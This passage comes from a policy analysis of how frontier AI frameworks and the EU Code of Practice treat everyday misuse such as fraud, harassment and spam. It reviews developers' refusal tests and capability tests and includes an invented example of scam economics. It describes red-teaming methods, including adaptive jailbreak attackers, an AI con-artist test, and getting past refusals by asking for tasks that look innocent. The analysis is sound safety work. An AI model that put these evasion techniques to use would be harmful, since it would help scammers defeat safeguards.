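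- **Harmful manipulation:** a model enables the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs. It does so by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised messages.

Developers must also look for systemic risks beyond those the Code specifies. They start by listing possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include risks to economic security, privacy and public mental health, and risks from illegal content, hateful content and non-consensual intimate images.

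When drawing up the list, a developer has to consider what it has learned from monitoring its models after release. One of the Code's suggested methods is to collect information about breaches of a model's use restrictions and the incidents that follow. OpenAI's investigations of Cambodian scam networks produce this kind of information. The developer must also consider any information supplied by the AI Office, the Commission body that receives developers' reports.

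The developer then decides which of the listed risks are systemic. A systemic risk has three essential characteristics: it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, it has a significant impact on the EU market, and that impact can spread at scale through the businesses and users that depend on the model. The Code treats speed and irreversibility only as contributing characteristics. The harm from fraud therefore does not have to be "instantaneous or irremediable", which is the requirement in OpenAI's criteria that fraud has the most difficulty meeting.

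### Whether fraud and harassment can qualify

Both could qualify under the Code, although it doesn't name either. The Code doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident or reach a minimum loss, so a developer could count the million frauds of $1,100 together.

Mass fraud is easiest to count as a systemic risk if it is treated as harmful manipulation. A scammer who uses a model to send personalised lies to millions of people is trying to distort their behaviour by deception. The Code places particular emphasis on influence that takes place over several exchanges and that people can't reasonably detect, which describes a romance scam fairly well. If fraud falls under this heading, the developer must assess it without first deciding whether it has the three essential characteristics, because the Code treats all four named risks as systemic.

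This reading has limits. A few hundred targets are hardly a large population. The Code also describes the consequences of manipulation in terms of democratic processes and fundamental rights, which suggests its drafters were thinking more about politics than about stolen savings. But they did not restrict the category to politics, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects property.

A developer could instead treat fraud as an additional risk, probably to economic security. It would then have to show that the risk is specific to the most advanced models. Much current fraud would not meet that requirement, because older models and many open-weight models can already translate a scammer's messages. The requirement would be much easier to meet for a model that could run a whole romance scam by itself.

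Harassment fits better as an additional risk than as manipulation, since a campaign usually targets one person or a small group. Threats and forged documents can damage privacy, mental health and freedom of expression, all of which appear in the Code. But a developer could again object that writing abuse in bulk doesn't require an advanced model. The drafters' statement supports a strict reading, because in it they ask the Commission to apply the obligations only to risks specific to the frontier of AI capabilities.

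If a developer classified fraud as systemic, it would have to do most of what current practice leaves out. It would have to test the model with methods at least as good as the state of the art (the Code gives human uplift studies as one example), estimate the probability and severity of harm, and withhold the model if the risk was unacceptable. For the four named risks, a developer must define measurable risk tiers, which are levels of capability much like the thresholds in a frontier safety framework, and at least one tier must be above the model's current level. For an additional risk such as fraud, it could use other criteria if tiers were unsuitable.

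All of this depends on how broadly a developer looks for risks. A sample framework that METR (2025) wrote for companies following the Code includes economic security among the risks to review. The review could therefore cover fraud, but only if someone at the company raises it.

### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May to explain how it meets the new requirements. The document is the company's official framework under California's law and the public summary of a fuller framework it keeps under the EU Code. It is OpenAI's first framework to cover manipulation since the company dropped persuasion.

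OpenAI's document covers the Code's four named risks, and its general definition of systemic risk includes a version of California's single-incident test. OpenAI's version mentions more than 50 "fatalities", whereas California also counts serious injuries. But OpenAI introduces the test with the word "including", so the definition doesn't rule out other kinds of severe harm.

Harmful manipulation gets much less detail than the other three categories. Cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control each have three risk tiers, with descriptions of what a model at each tier could do. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and writes that "this risk tier" may change substantially, but it never describes the tier.

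The document sets no pre-release test for manipulation either. OpenAI currently estimates the severity and probability of harm for the other three categories, but says it is in the early stages of working out how to assess manipulation. It argues that monitoring after release addresses many manipulation risks, such as influence operations, better than testing beforehand. This is partly reasonable, because influence operations depend on fake accounts and an audience that a pre-release test can't fully reproduce. But Google already tests its models for manipulation before release, so some testing is possible.

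OpenAI specifies only post-deployment monitoring as a safeguard for this category. The monitoring tools it lists elsewhere in the document for systemic risks in general are largely the ones an abuse team uses. OpenAI was already relying on such a team when it stopped tracking persuasion, so the new document restores the category without changing much about how the company handles it.

OpenAI does not mention scams under harmful manipulation. Its examples are influence operations, election interference and other campaigns to manipulate public opinion or undermine democracy. Its definition of the category, the "strategic distortion of human behavior", is broad enough to include fraud, but it omits the Code's references to deception and personalised targeting, which fit scams best.

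A scam that a model ran by itself could come under loss of control instead, because OpenAI includes in that category autonomous conduct that would be theft if a person did it. But the category's tiers concern how independently a model can work and how well it can evade monitoring, not how many people it could defraud. Scams that people run with a model's help, including the ones in Poipet, have no clear place in any of the four categories.

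This treatment of manipulation is hard to reconcile with the Code, which requires tests and measurable tiers for all four named risks. Readers can't tell from the public summary whether OpenAI complies, because the fuller framework may contain the tests and tiers. The AI Office is entitled to an unredacted copy of that framework, but the public is not.

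## Arguments for and against separating catastrophic from everyday misuse

Companies and legislators have said little to justify keeping fraud out of the frameworks, but researchers have made a fuller case. They argue that developers should reserve release gates for irreversible harm, that a model can't tell a scam from an ordinary message, that banks and platforms are better placed to stop fraud, and that abuse teams learn from each case. Some of these researchers also provide the best evidence against separating catastrophic from everyday misuse.

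### Harm that leaves no time to react

Holding back a model has a serious downside because everyone with a legitimate use for it has to wait too. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, accepts that downside only for dangers whose damage would remain very large even after society had responded. Fraud is his example of a danger that can fail this test. If a model proved very useful for fraud, early cases might push banks to invest in detection, including detection that uses the same kind of AI, before the losses grew too large. Society would have no such chance to respond to a released pathogen. The Frontier Model Forum likewise argues that extreme risks typically come without adequate warning signs, so developers may not have time to react.

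Karnofsky also asks how hard the protection is to build. If a quick, inexpensive measure would remove most of a danger, a company can adopt it when the danger appears and doesn't need to promise in advance to delay a release. He gives reliable refusal as an example of a difficult protection, because users can talk models into breaking their rules. That applies equally to scams and weapons, so fraud doesn't clearly fail this part of his test.

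Small losses add up, which is the main problem with relying on society to respond. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) estimates the expected harm from each type of attack by multiplying the attempts per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the harm from each success. It subtracts the harm that would have happened without AI, then adds up the results for all types of attack. On this measure, unlike California's, a million small thefts count as much as one theft of the same total value.

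The FBI received 859,532 complaints of internet crime in 2024, with reported losses of $16.6 billion, or about $19,000 per complaint. Anterola and colleagues treat this as a lower bound and use a worldwide estimate for cybercrime of about $500 billion a year, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. If AI increased the $500 billion by 2%, it would add $10 billion a year, and a 20% increase would add $100 billion. Karnofsky uses these two amounts to define a catastrophe, applying the lower one to more likely events. The $500 billion is not an estimate of fraud, and it includes spending on defence, so the comparison shows only how much a small percentage increase could matter.

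The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges a related problem, which it calls "risk creep". If a developer compares each new model only with the models already available, each increase in risk may look too small to matter. Suppose ten successive models each make scams 10% more effective. The tenth model would make scams about 2.6 times as effective as they were at the start. Comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as OpenAI's example of the tools available in 2021, avoids this problem, but only for dangers that the company tracks.

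Defenders of the division can accept all this and still oppose a release gate, because losses that build up over a year leave a year to respond, and Karnofsky's test concerns the damage that remains after the response. This is a good reply as long as somebody notices the increase and can act on it. Karnofsky doesn't rule out every slow harm, though. One of his proposed thresholds is a dramatic improvement in the cost-effectiveness of professional persuasion, measured by how many people change their vote or take some other action per dollar spent. A tester could measure investment scams the same way.

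### Whether a model can recognise a scam

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that misuse usually depends on information the model doesn't have. A phishing email might tell an employee about an urgent deadline and ask her to open an attachment. The malicious part is the attachment, which the scammer doesn't have to give to the model. A model could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all, which would also block much ordinary marketing.

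*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) compares the harm a restriction prevents with the legitimate use it blocks. The result depends on how common and harmful the misuse is, and on how accurately the restriction identifies it.

Suppose that a developer receives a million legitimate requests for emails and 1,000 from scammers, and that a filter would stop 90% of the scammers' requests and 2% of the legitimate ones. It would block 900 scam emails and 20,000 legitimate ones, so it is worth having only if the average scam email does more than 22 times as much harm as the average legitimate one does good. Most recipients ignore scam emails, so the filter may not be worth having. But a single answer about a pathogen could do enough harm to justify a filter that blocks far more legitimate requests.

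This gives developers a reason to accept more false alarms over weapons than over fraud. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't justify separating the two, because they apply it to weapons as well. Most of what a bioterrorist would ask a model concerns synthetic biology in general, so in their view a model that couldn't help a bioterrorist would have to refuse to help with any bioengineering. If they are right, the frameworks' safeguards for biology have the same weakness as a filter for phishing, and their argument supports moving defences out of the model for both kinds of misuse.

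They allow a few exceptions. AI-generated child sexual abuse material is harmful whatever anyone does with it, so a model can refuse to produce it without needing the context. They first put non-consensual intimate images in the same group, then corrected themselves, because a model can't determine whether the person in the picture consented. They still think it reasonable for a developer to block all nude images, since users lose much less than they would if a model refused to write emails. A short reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, generalises from cases like these to argue that some protections belong in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that blanket statements either way don't help.

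The context argument is also about refusal, and is much weaker against capability tests. A tester can measure how many people would fall for a model's messages without guessing what any user intends. Narayanan and Kapoor support such tests. They want red teams, testers who act as attackers, to find out what the newest models make possible, for example whether a model can research a victim, write the email, take over the account and hide the evidence. The results would give email providers and others time to prepare.

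They don't expect developers to do this well on their own. A company that finds its model is good at fraud, and can't prevent it, has to admit that it is knowingly releasing a tool for fraud. The company is better off not finding out, so they recommend that outside organisations lead the tests. This is a serious problem for the argument that the division is acceptable because developers will look into everyday misuse separately.

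### Banks, platforms and email filters

An email filter can often inspect a malicious attachment that the model has no access to. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put most defences where an attacker uses a model's output. Anderljung and Hazell describe misuse as a chain in which someone acquires the means, the misuse does harm, and society responds. Measures at the later links are usually better targeted because more facts are available by then. A bank, for instance, can see that a customer is sending her savings to an account she has never paid before.

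Such defences can be very effective. Anderljung and Hazell cite an estimate by researchers at Microsoft and Google that people would see 300 times as much spam if companies didn't invest in stopping it. The law can also give the right company a reason to invest. In the United States, cardholders can dispute unauthorised credit card charges above $50, which encourages card companies to improve their security. This works less well for romance scams, because the victims authorise the payments themselves.

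Harassment is harder still, since the target may be hurt before any platform acts, and there is no bank to intervene. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, point out that some content does harm even when everyone knows it is fake. People are also unreliable at spotting fakes. In one study they cite, warning labels raised the share of AI-generated videos that participants identified correctly from 10.7% to only 21.6%. In another, listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real speaker 80% of the time.

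Narayanan and Kapoor concede that defences outside the model impose "a great cost on the rest of society", while developers profit from the model's beneficial uses. They believe developers should bear some of this cost but see no legal way to make them. A bank may well be the best place to stop a fraudulent payment, but that doesn't show that the developer should be free to make the bank's job harder without warning it.

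### Learning after the fact

An abuse team has some advantages over a test before release. It can look for patterns across an account's messages, and it may be able to match the account to a scam that has already taken place, which is much better evidence of intent than any single message. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the risk of losing an account or being prosecuted may deter scammers. Because everyday misuse is so frequent, the team can also learn from one case and do better in the next.

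But if a new model is much better at fraud than the last, the first evidence may come from victims, many of whom don't report it. Bengio and colleagues found that embarrassment and fear of further harm discourage people and institutions from reporting AI-enabled fraud. There is still limited systematic data on how common and severe these crimes are, so an abuse team could easily mistake a real increase for better reporting, or miss it.

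One reply is that large jumps are unlikely while safeguards hold. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) found that information from current text models gave relatively little uplift unless users tried extensively to get round the safeguards. Yet a jump doesn't have to be very large to matter, because deterrence depends on whether a scam is profitable.

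### An invented example of a ban that comes too late

The figures in this example are invented. A scammer pays £40 to set up an account and £2 a day to run it. The account sends 500 messages a day, and one recipient in 50,000 loses £1,000. On average, the account brings in £10 a day (500 ÷ 50,000 × £1,000), or £8 after running costs, so the scammer recovers the setup cost in 5 days (£40 ÷ £8).

A ban deters this scammer only if it comes within those 5 days. If the abuse team bans each account after 4 days, he loses £8 per account and, if he realises this, gives up.

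Then a developer releases a better model that doubles the success rate to one recipient in 25,000. The account now brings in £20 a day, or £18 after running costs, so it breaks even after about 2.2 days (£40 ÷ £18). The table shows the average profit or loss on each account.

| Day of the ban | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | £24 loss | £4 loss |
| 4 | £8 loss | £32 profit |
| 5 | Breaks even | £50 profit |
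| 10 | £40 profit | £140 profit |

The abuse team is as fast as before, but its bans no longer deter scammers. Someone who previously had no reason to open a second account now has reason to open a thousand. Under Anterola and colleagues' formula, this is worse than a doubling because the success rate has doubled and the number of attempts may grow far more. The company would also ban many more accounts and might mistake that for progress.

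It could restore the deterrent by banning accounts within 2.2 days. If it still needed 4 days, it could make each account cost more than £72 to set up, perhaps by checking identities, or limit each account to fewer than 300 messages a day. These measures don't require holding the model back, but someone has to know, preferably before release, that the success rate is about to double. The example is therefore a better argument for capability tests than for release gates, unless the tests reveal an increase that the abuse team can't handle.

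The example leaves out a good deal:

- **Time:** a romance scam can take weeks to pay, and a ban in the meantime may not end the conversation. The scammer can carry on by hand or with another company's model.
- **Separate accounts:** scammers usually need one account for the AI model and others for messaging and receiving money. Losing one doesn't necessarily cost them the rest.
- **Luck:** with the old model, an account finds a victim only once every 100 days on average. Most accounts would earn nothing before a ban, and only someone running many of them could rely on the average.
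- **Other costs:** the scammer pays no wages and never goes to prison.
- **Detection:** a better model might write messages that are harder to spot, which would delay the ban. It might also help the abuse team find accounts sooner, or help banks stop more payments.

Some of these omissions favour the scammer and others favour the defenders, so the example can't show how much a real model would increase fraud. The break-even point changes whenever the success rate does, so an abuse team that measures only its own speed will miss those changes.

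### When there is no account to ban

When a model is open-weight, its developer has no account to ban. Users can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards, as Bengio and colleagues describe, and nobody can recall every copy. Websites can delete the copies they host, which stops many casual offenders, but anyone who has already downloaded the model can keep using it. If the scammer in the example ran such a model on his own computer, a developer's ban could never cost him money. He would still need social media and bank accounts, so only platforms and banks could stop him.

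Anterola and colleagues multiply a model's expected harm by a number that depends on how the developer releases it. The number is 1 for a model available to the public through the developer's own service. It is lower if access is restricted and can be higher if the weights are open. The numbers are illustrative, so they don't measure how much worse open release is. But the method shows why a developer that tests a hosted model and finds the risk acceptable can't assume the same of an open copy.

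Defenders reply that open models also weaken the case for release gates. If a scammer can download a good enough model, holding back a slightly better one achieves little. Bengio and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that the best open models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, argue that controlling which models exist and who gets them becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it hinders good uses along with bad ones. They want society to put more effort into reducing the harm that a given capability does once it has spread. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* makes a related comparison with nuclear weapons. Nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy and were enforceable partly because the weapons depend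 on enriched uranium, while copying a model file requires no such material.

Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* suggests making better use of "adaptation buffers", the time between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and its spread to many others. Banks could use that time to prepare for a model that runs whole romance scams, for example. This is a practical answer to the open-weight problem, but the buffer is of little use unless someone tests for the capability when it first appears. Otherwise, the first sign may be a wave of victims after an open release, when most of the time to prepare has passed.

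The risk added by releasing a model openly also depends on the type of misuse. Narayanan, Kapoor and others compared open models with the tools people already had. They found that open models added little risk from automated searches for software flaws but substantial risk from non-consensual intimate images. Most frameworks cover hacking but not such images, so these findings suggest that they give closer scrutiny to the misuse with the smaller added risk. However, the comparison covered only one kind of hacking, and more capable models may have changed the result since.

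Developers can still reduce some of this danger before release. Bengio and colleagues report that removing harmful material from training data can be ten times as effective at preventing malicious retraining as defences added afterwards. They consider this promising for sexual images. It would probably do less against fraud, because models learn to write friendly, convincing messages from innocent text. For an open-weight model that is good at fraud, the release decision may be the developer's last effective safeguard, so such models are the strongest case for a release gate on everyday misuse.

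### Blind spots in the frameworks

Several reviews have criticised how companies choose the dangers in their frameworks. Bengio and colleagues found that the frameworks tend to focus on some risks and give less emphasis to prominent ones such as unlawful surveillance and non-consensual intimate images. In a survey they cite, 2.2% of more than 16,000 people in ten countries said someone had made such images of them. They also note exceptions, such as NVIDIA's framework, which includes unlawful discrimination at scale, and Cohere's, which includes child sexual exploitation.

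Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, find "blind spots" in how companies look for risks. They propose that a developer exclude a known risk from its assessment only if scientists agree that the risk is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model, and that it explain the decision in writing. Fraud would be hard to exclude under this rule because scammers already use these models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) applied a similar standard to Meta's earlier framework and found no justification for Meta's choice of cybersecurity, chemical and biological risks.

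A defender could answer that every addition takes staff and attention away from the worst dangers. Bengio and colleagues made a similar choice when they narrowed their 2026 report to risks at the frontier of AI. They dropped subjects such as bias and privacy, which the previous edition had covered, but kept a section on scams and intimate images. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also treats crime and other misuse as one of the areas under most pressure now, while recognising that catastrophic risks could have severe consequences.

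How much staff time and attention each risk takes depends on what a company has to do about it. Campos and colleagues' rule concerns which risks a developer assesses, and a developer could assess fraud without treating it like a biological weapon. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) included simulated fraud in its tests of leading models, so a frontier risk assessment can cover it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that outside auditors examine fraud and intimate images alongside weapons and cyberattacks. Using outside auditors would also help with the incentive problem that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, because an auditor doesn't have a model to sell.

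## What developers test before releasing a model

OpenAI and Anthropic both test how a new model responds to requests for everyday misuse and compare the results with those of earlier models. They publish far less about how well the model would carry out these requests if it complied. Anthropic measures this for covert influence campaigns, in which someone uses fake accounts to sway the public. For fraud, harassment and spam, nearly all the results the two companies highlight are about whether the model refuses.

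This is a change for OpenAI, which once held back a model largely because it worried about spam and fake news, and later rated how persuasive its models were.

### From GPT-2 to the persuasion ratings

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue any text a user gave it, but released only a small version. It explained in *Better Language Models and Their Implications* that people might use the full model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and mass-produce spam, phishing messages and abusive posts. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, so concern about everyday misuse delayed the full release by nine months.

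The delay left time for a simple capability test. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found texts by different versions of GPT-2. The version released in May scored 6.07 out of 10, the August version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The full model's texts were therefore only slightly more credible than the August version's, and OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. The survey measured what the full model could do compared with its predecessors, though a credible article doesn't necessarily mislead many people.

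OpenAI's first safety framework, published in 2023, introduced a formal rating for persuasion risk. According to the GPT-4o system card (2024), participants read articles by the model or talked to it about political topics, and OpenAI compared the change in their opinions with the effect of articles by professional writers. GPT-4o was no more persuasive than the writers overall, but it did better in 3 of 12 comparisons. OpenAI rated the persuasion risk of its text "medium", just above the threshold between "low" and "medium".

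The model's voice did worse in comparison with humans. In a study of more than 3,800 people, its audio clips had 78% of the effect of human recordings, and its conversations had 65% of the effect of talking to a person. OpenAI rated the voice "low". Neither rating blocked the release, because only a "high" rating would have done so.

OpenAI's MakeMePay test, which it ran on its o1 models later in 2024, was closer to fraud than tests of whether a model can change someone's mind about a policy. One AI model played a con artist and tried to get money out of another model, which had an imaginary $100 to spend. OpenAI measured how often the con artist received a payment and how much of the money it got. The results are weak evidence of how people would behave, but a company that ran the test on each new model could at least see whether the con artist was improving. Such tests stopped counting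 towards release decisions when OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in April 2025.

### Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. The table shows the findings on everyday misuse highlighted in the summaries of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, and results from Anthropic's website.

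| Misuse | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | No separate result | Refusal test: safer than GPT-5.6 Sol, its predecessor |
| Harassment | Refusal test of a related misuse: worse than Claude Opus 5 in long conversations about tracking and surveillance | No separate result |
| Spam | Refusal test: refused 79.5% of harmful computer tasks, a set that includes "abuse at scale" | No separate result |
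| Influence campaigns | Refusal test: worse than Opus 5 in long conversations. Capability test: more capable than Opus 5 | No separate result |
| Could a bad result delay release? | No stated limit | Models have to meet a "safety bar", but OpenAI gives no figure for it |

A company may have run a test even where the entry is "No separate result". Both companies also test their models against their policies as a whole, which forbid fraud and harassment. On these general tests, Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5, though it gave slightly fewer harmless answers to single requests, mainly because of requests about illegal drugs.

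OpenAI's main set of tests, the Production Benchmarks, uses conversations that resemble difficult cases from real use. The company chose cases that its existing models handled badly, because those models had scored almost perfectly on its older tests. A reply passes if neither the model's words nor its actions break OpenAI's safety policies, so the model can pass without refusing outright. OpenAI runs the tests without the classifiers and other safeguards that surround the released product. Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on all of these tests.

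Choosing the hardest cases makes the tests good at detecting progress on known weaknesses, but the scores don't measure how often the model would help an average scammer, and OpenAI warns against reading them that way. Readers also can't track long-term progress by comparing scores across system cards, because OpenAI changes its policies, test conversations and grading over time and considers most scores from older cards not directly comparable. It instead reruns the tests on a few recent models, so readers can see whether Astra is safer than Sol but not how much OpenAI's models have improved since GPT-4o.

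The finding on fraud comes from tests of Astra as an agent, a model that takes actions as well as writing text. An agent might have access to a user's email or other services, and OpenAI grades both what it does there and its final answer. OpenAI found Astra better at recognising harmful requests and avoiding harmful actions. This is useful evidence about how Astra responds when someone openly asks it to commit fraud, but a scammer has reason to hide that purpose.

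OpenAI also tests whether attackers can talk the model out of refusing, but it concentrates on more dangerous subjects. Its fixed set of attacks covers biology, violence and cybersecurity. In a second test, an automated attacker adapts to the model's answers and tries again, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any attempt. This is a much better standard for high-volume misuse than a score for single requests. If a model refuses 99% of the time and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of getting help at least once (1 − 0.99^100).

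### Anthropic's computer tasks

The computer tasks in the table come closer to bulk abuse. Anthropic gave its models control of a computer in a closed test environment, asked them to carry out 112 harmful tasks, and measured how often each model refused. Some tasks involved spying on people or gathering their data without consent, others involved producing and distributing harmful material, and the rest were what Anthropic calls "abuse at scale".

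| Model | Harmful computer tasks refused |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 79.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 79.5% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 82.6% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 87.5% |

Opus 5.5 failed to refuse about one task in five, and it refused less often than Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released earlier the same month. In a similar test of 61 harmful coding requests, such as writing malware, Opus 5.5 refused 81.0% and Mythos 5.1 refused 88.5%. So a newer model isn't necessarily better at refusing, and Anthropic released Opus 5.5 despite its lower scores.

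The fifth of requests that the models didn't refuse may be less alarming than it looks, because Anthropic tested the models without the extra safeguards in its products, and a model that doesn't refuse a task can still fail at it. But the test didn't measure how often the models failed. Two models that each refuse 80% of requests to set up bulk accounts would get the same score, even if one got 5 accounts past a website's checks before the site blocked it and the other got 5,000.

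### How Anthropic tests for election misuse

Anthropic describes its election test in more detail than its other tests, and Haiku 5.5, a small model released in October 2026, scored close to perfect on it. The test overlaps with everyday misuse because sending voters false information in bulk is a form of spam.

The first part has 600 single requests based on patterns Anthropic sees in real use. Half are harmful, such as requests for false information about how to vote or for messages meant to frighten people away from voting. The other half are legitimate questions about elections, which the model should answer. These questions are included to catch a model that gets a good safety score by refusing everything.

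Haiku 5.5 responded safely to all 300 harmful requests, both on Claude's website and through the API, which developers use to build Claude into their own products. It refused 0.33% of the legitimate requests, or 1 in 300. Its predecessor, Haiku 4.5, refused none, but the difference is within the margin of error.

In the second part, another AI model plays a user who tries over several messages to get Claude to break the rules. Anthropic's policy experts write the instructions for this user. A conversation counts as a success only if Claude responds appropriately throughout.

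| Model | Success through the API | Success on Claude's website |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 93% | 87% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 99% | 98% |

On the website, the share of conversations in which the model responded inappropriately fell from 13% to 2%. A campaign that relied on openly asking Claude for election lies would find the new model much harder to use.

### When the request looks innocent

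A careful campaigner would instead ask Claude to write a short, friendly reminder with the date and opening hours of a polling station and translate it into six languages. He could then change the date himself. Both requests belong among the 300 that Claude is supposed to answer. The test would rightly count its help as correct, because nearly everyone who asks for such a reminder wants people to vote.

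The same applies to the translations that scam networks have requested from ChatGPT. If a new model translates an affectionate message into more natural Indonesian, it helps both honest users and scammers, and no refusal score will change.

A refusal score may cover only a small share of misuse. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that scammers make 1,000 requests, of which 950 look innocent and 50 openly mention a scam. A model that refuses every open request and answers every innocent-looking one gets perfect marks in both halves of a test like Anthropic's, but it still helps the scammers 950 times. Training it to refuse better can't reduce that number unless it also starts refusing honest people who ask for the same things.

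OpenAI has begun to test for harm that can't be recognized from a single message. It tested Astra on difficult conversations about self-harm and violence in which the user's intention became clear only from the whole conversation, and reports significant gains. It also tested a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations. The same approach could help with a scammer who reveals over an afternoon that the affectionate messages are going to forty different men, but not with one who pastes in a single message at a time, from a new account each time.

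For requests that look innocent, a developer has to run a capability test, which measures how useful the answers are. Anthropic has such a test for influence campaigns.

### A capability test for influence campaigns

Anthropic introduced this test with Claude Mythos Preview earlier in 2026. According to *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a set of online notes on the method, the model gets tools for operating on simulated social media platforms. It has to write good posts and also keep its campaign going from start to finish, despite moderation and opposition. One of the two scenarios is a fake grassroots campaign to stop people from voting.

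Anthropic runs the test on a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has had less training to refuse. A low score therefore reflects a lack of skill more than refusals. The election test differs in this respect, although both tests deal with misleading voters.

Before release, Anthropic found that the helpful-only version of Opus 5.5 was more capable at influence operations than Opus 5 and slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1. It also found that the ordinary version of Opus 5.5 was worse than Opus 5 at handling long conversations about influence operations.

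It released the model anyway, which may well have been reasonable. Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Claude Fable 5.1 apart from its safeguards, and Fable 5.1 was already available to the public. Someone who wanted Claude's help with an influence campaign would have gained little from switching to Opus 5.5. But developers could use the same reasoning to justify each step in a gradual increase in risk, which the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep", by comparing each new model with one that is already out.

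In the summary, Anthropic ranks the models without giving the size of the gaps, so "more capable" could mean a slightly smoother operation or a far more effective one. The test also has no comparison group of human campaigners using older tools, so it can show that one Claude model is better than another but can't measure uplift.

Skill at influence campaigns doesn't rise steadily from one release to the next. In its summary of Fable 5.1, Anthropic gives results for two scenarios that appear to come from the same test. A helpful-only version of Claude Mythos 5 succeeded less often than Claude Opus 4.8, which came out slightly earlier. Anthropic judged that these models would need substantial human direction for many steps. If a newer model can do worse, developers have to test this skill directly rather than assume it follows general ability.

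The law may have influenced Anthropic's decision to measure this misuse and not others. According to the notes, the test measures uplift through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting at scale, which is very close to the definition of harmful manipulation in the EU's Code of Practice. The Code doesn't mention fraud or harassment, and Anthropic doesn't highlight a capability test for either.

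The test has no published pass mark. Anthropic reports it under agentic safety, separately from the evaluations its safety framework requires. Anthropic uses those evaluations to decide which safeguards a model needs, and they cover chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and the risk that a model acts in ways Anthropic did not intend. For Opus 5.5, the result on biological weapons led Anthropic to deploy the model with real-time classifiers and restrictions on some biology research. Anthropic does not attribute any such decision to the influence-campaign result.

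### Why small models need their own tests

Anthropic does less capability testing on its smaller models. It concluded that Sonnet 5.5 was below the company's higher thresholds for weapons and autonomy because the more capable Opus 5.5 was below them. For Haiku 5.5, Anthropic tested biological and chemical ability only with automated tests and skipped the trials with human experts and participants, because the model wasn't at the frontier.

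This makes sense for weapons, because if the best model can't help design a new pathogen, a weaker one presumably can't either. It makes much less sense for spam, because spammers care about the cost of each message as well as its quality. They also send messages in high volume, and Anthropic advertises Haiku 5.5 as a fast model for "high-volume work".

In a hypothetical case, a scammer can choose between a large model that costs 10 cents per conversation and a small one that costs 1 cent. The scammer gets money from 2 in every 1,000 people with the large model and 1 in every 1,000 with the small one. $100 then buys 1,000 conversations and 2 victims on the large model, or 10,000 conversations and 10 victims on the small one, if the scammer has enough phone numbers and accounts to reach that many people. A test that compares only how persuasive the models are would rank the large one as more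 dangerous, even though the small one could do five times as much harm on the same budget.

A framework built around the most capable model will therefore tend to miss this danger, even if the company adds fraud to its list. To catch it, the developer would have to measure success per dollar and repeat the test whenever it released a cheaper model or cut the price of an old one. Anthropic did run its refusal tests on Haiku 5.5, which did much better than Haiku 4.5. It matters whether small models refuse, because the people most interested in low prices are likely to use them.

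### Anthropic's wider assessment of harms

Anthropic has a method for assessing harms outside its safety framework. *Our approach to understanding and addressing AI harms*, published in April 2025, lists five kinds: physical, psychological, economic, societal, and harm to people's autonomy. Staff consider how likely a harm is, how many people it would affect, how long it would last, how much the AI contributes to it, and whether Anthropic can do anything about it. Fraud fits under economic harm and harassment under psychological harm, and both can be worth examining even if they don't cause deaths or billions of dollars in losses.

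Anthropic's main example was computer use, Claude's ability to operate a computer by clicking and typing. The company looked at the kinds of software Claude might operate and how someone could misuse each. Automating banking software could help with fraud, and automating messaging programs could help with phishing and influence campaigns. Anthropic used this assessment when setting up monitoring and enforcement for the feature. While testing computer use, the company found that Claude could help people generate and distribute spam.

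This is probably the closest thing to a pre-release review of everyday misuse that either company has described. It covers more kinds of harm than a refusal test and, unlike a report published on release day, can change how a product works. But the five kinds of harm are a guide for judgment, and Anthropic set no thresholds for them. Two careful reviewers could agree that a feature makes fraud easier and still disagree about whether to release it, and the method gives them no way to resolve the disagreement.

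### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

A review that relies on monitoring and enforcement can't do much for an open-weight model, because the developer doesn't see what people do with their copies. OpenAI faced this problem in August 2025 when it released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Before the release, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous a well-equipped attacker could make the larger model, and they described the results in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

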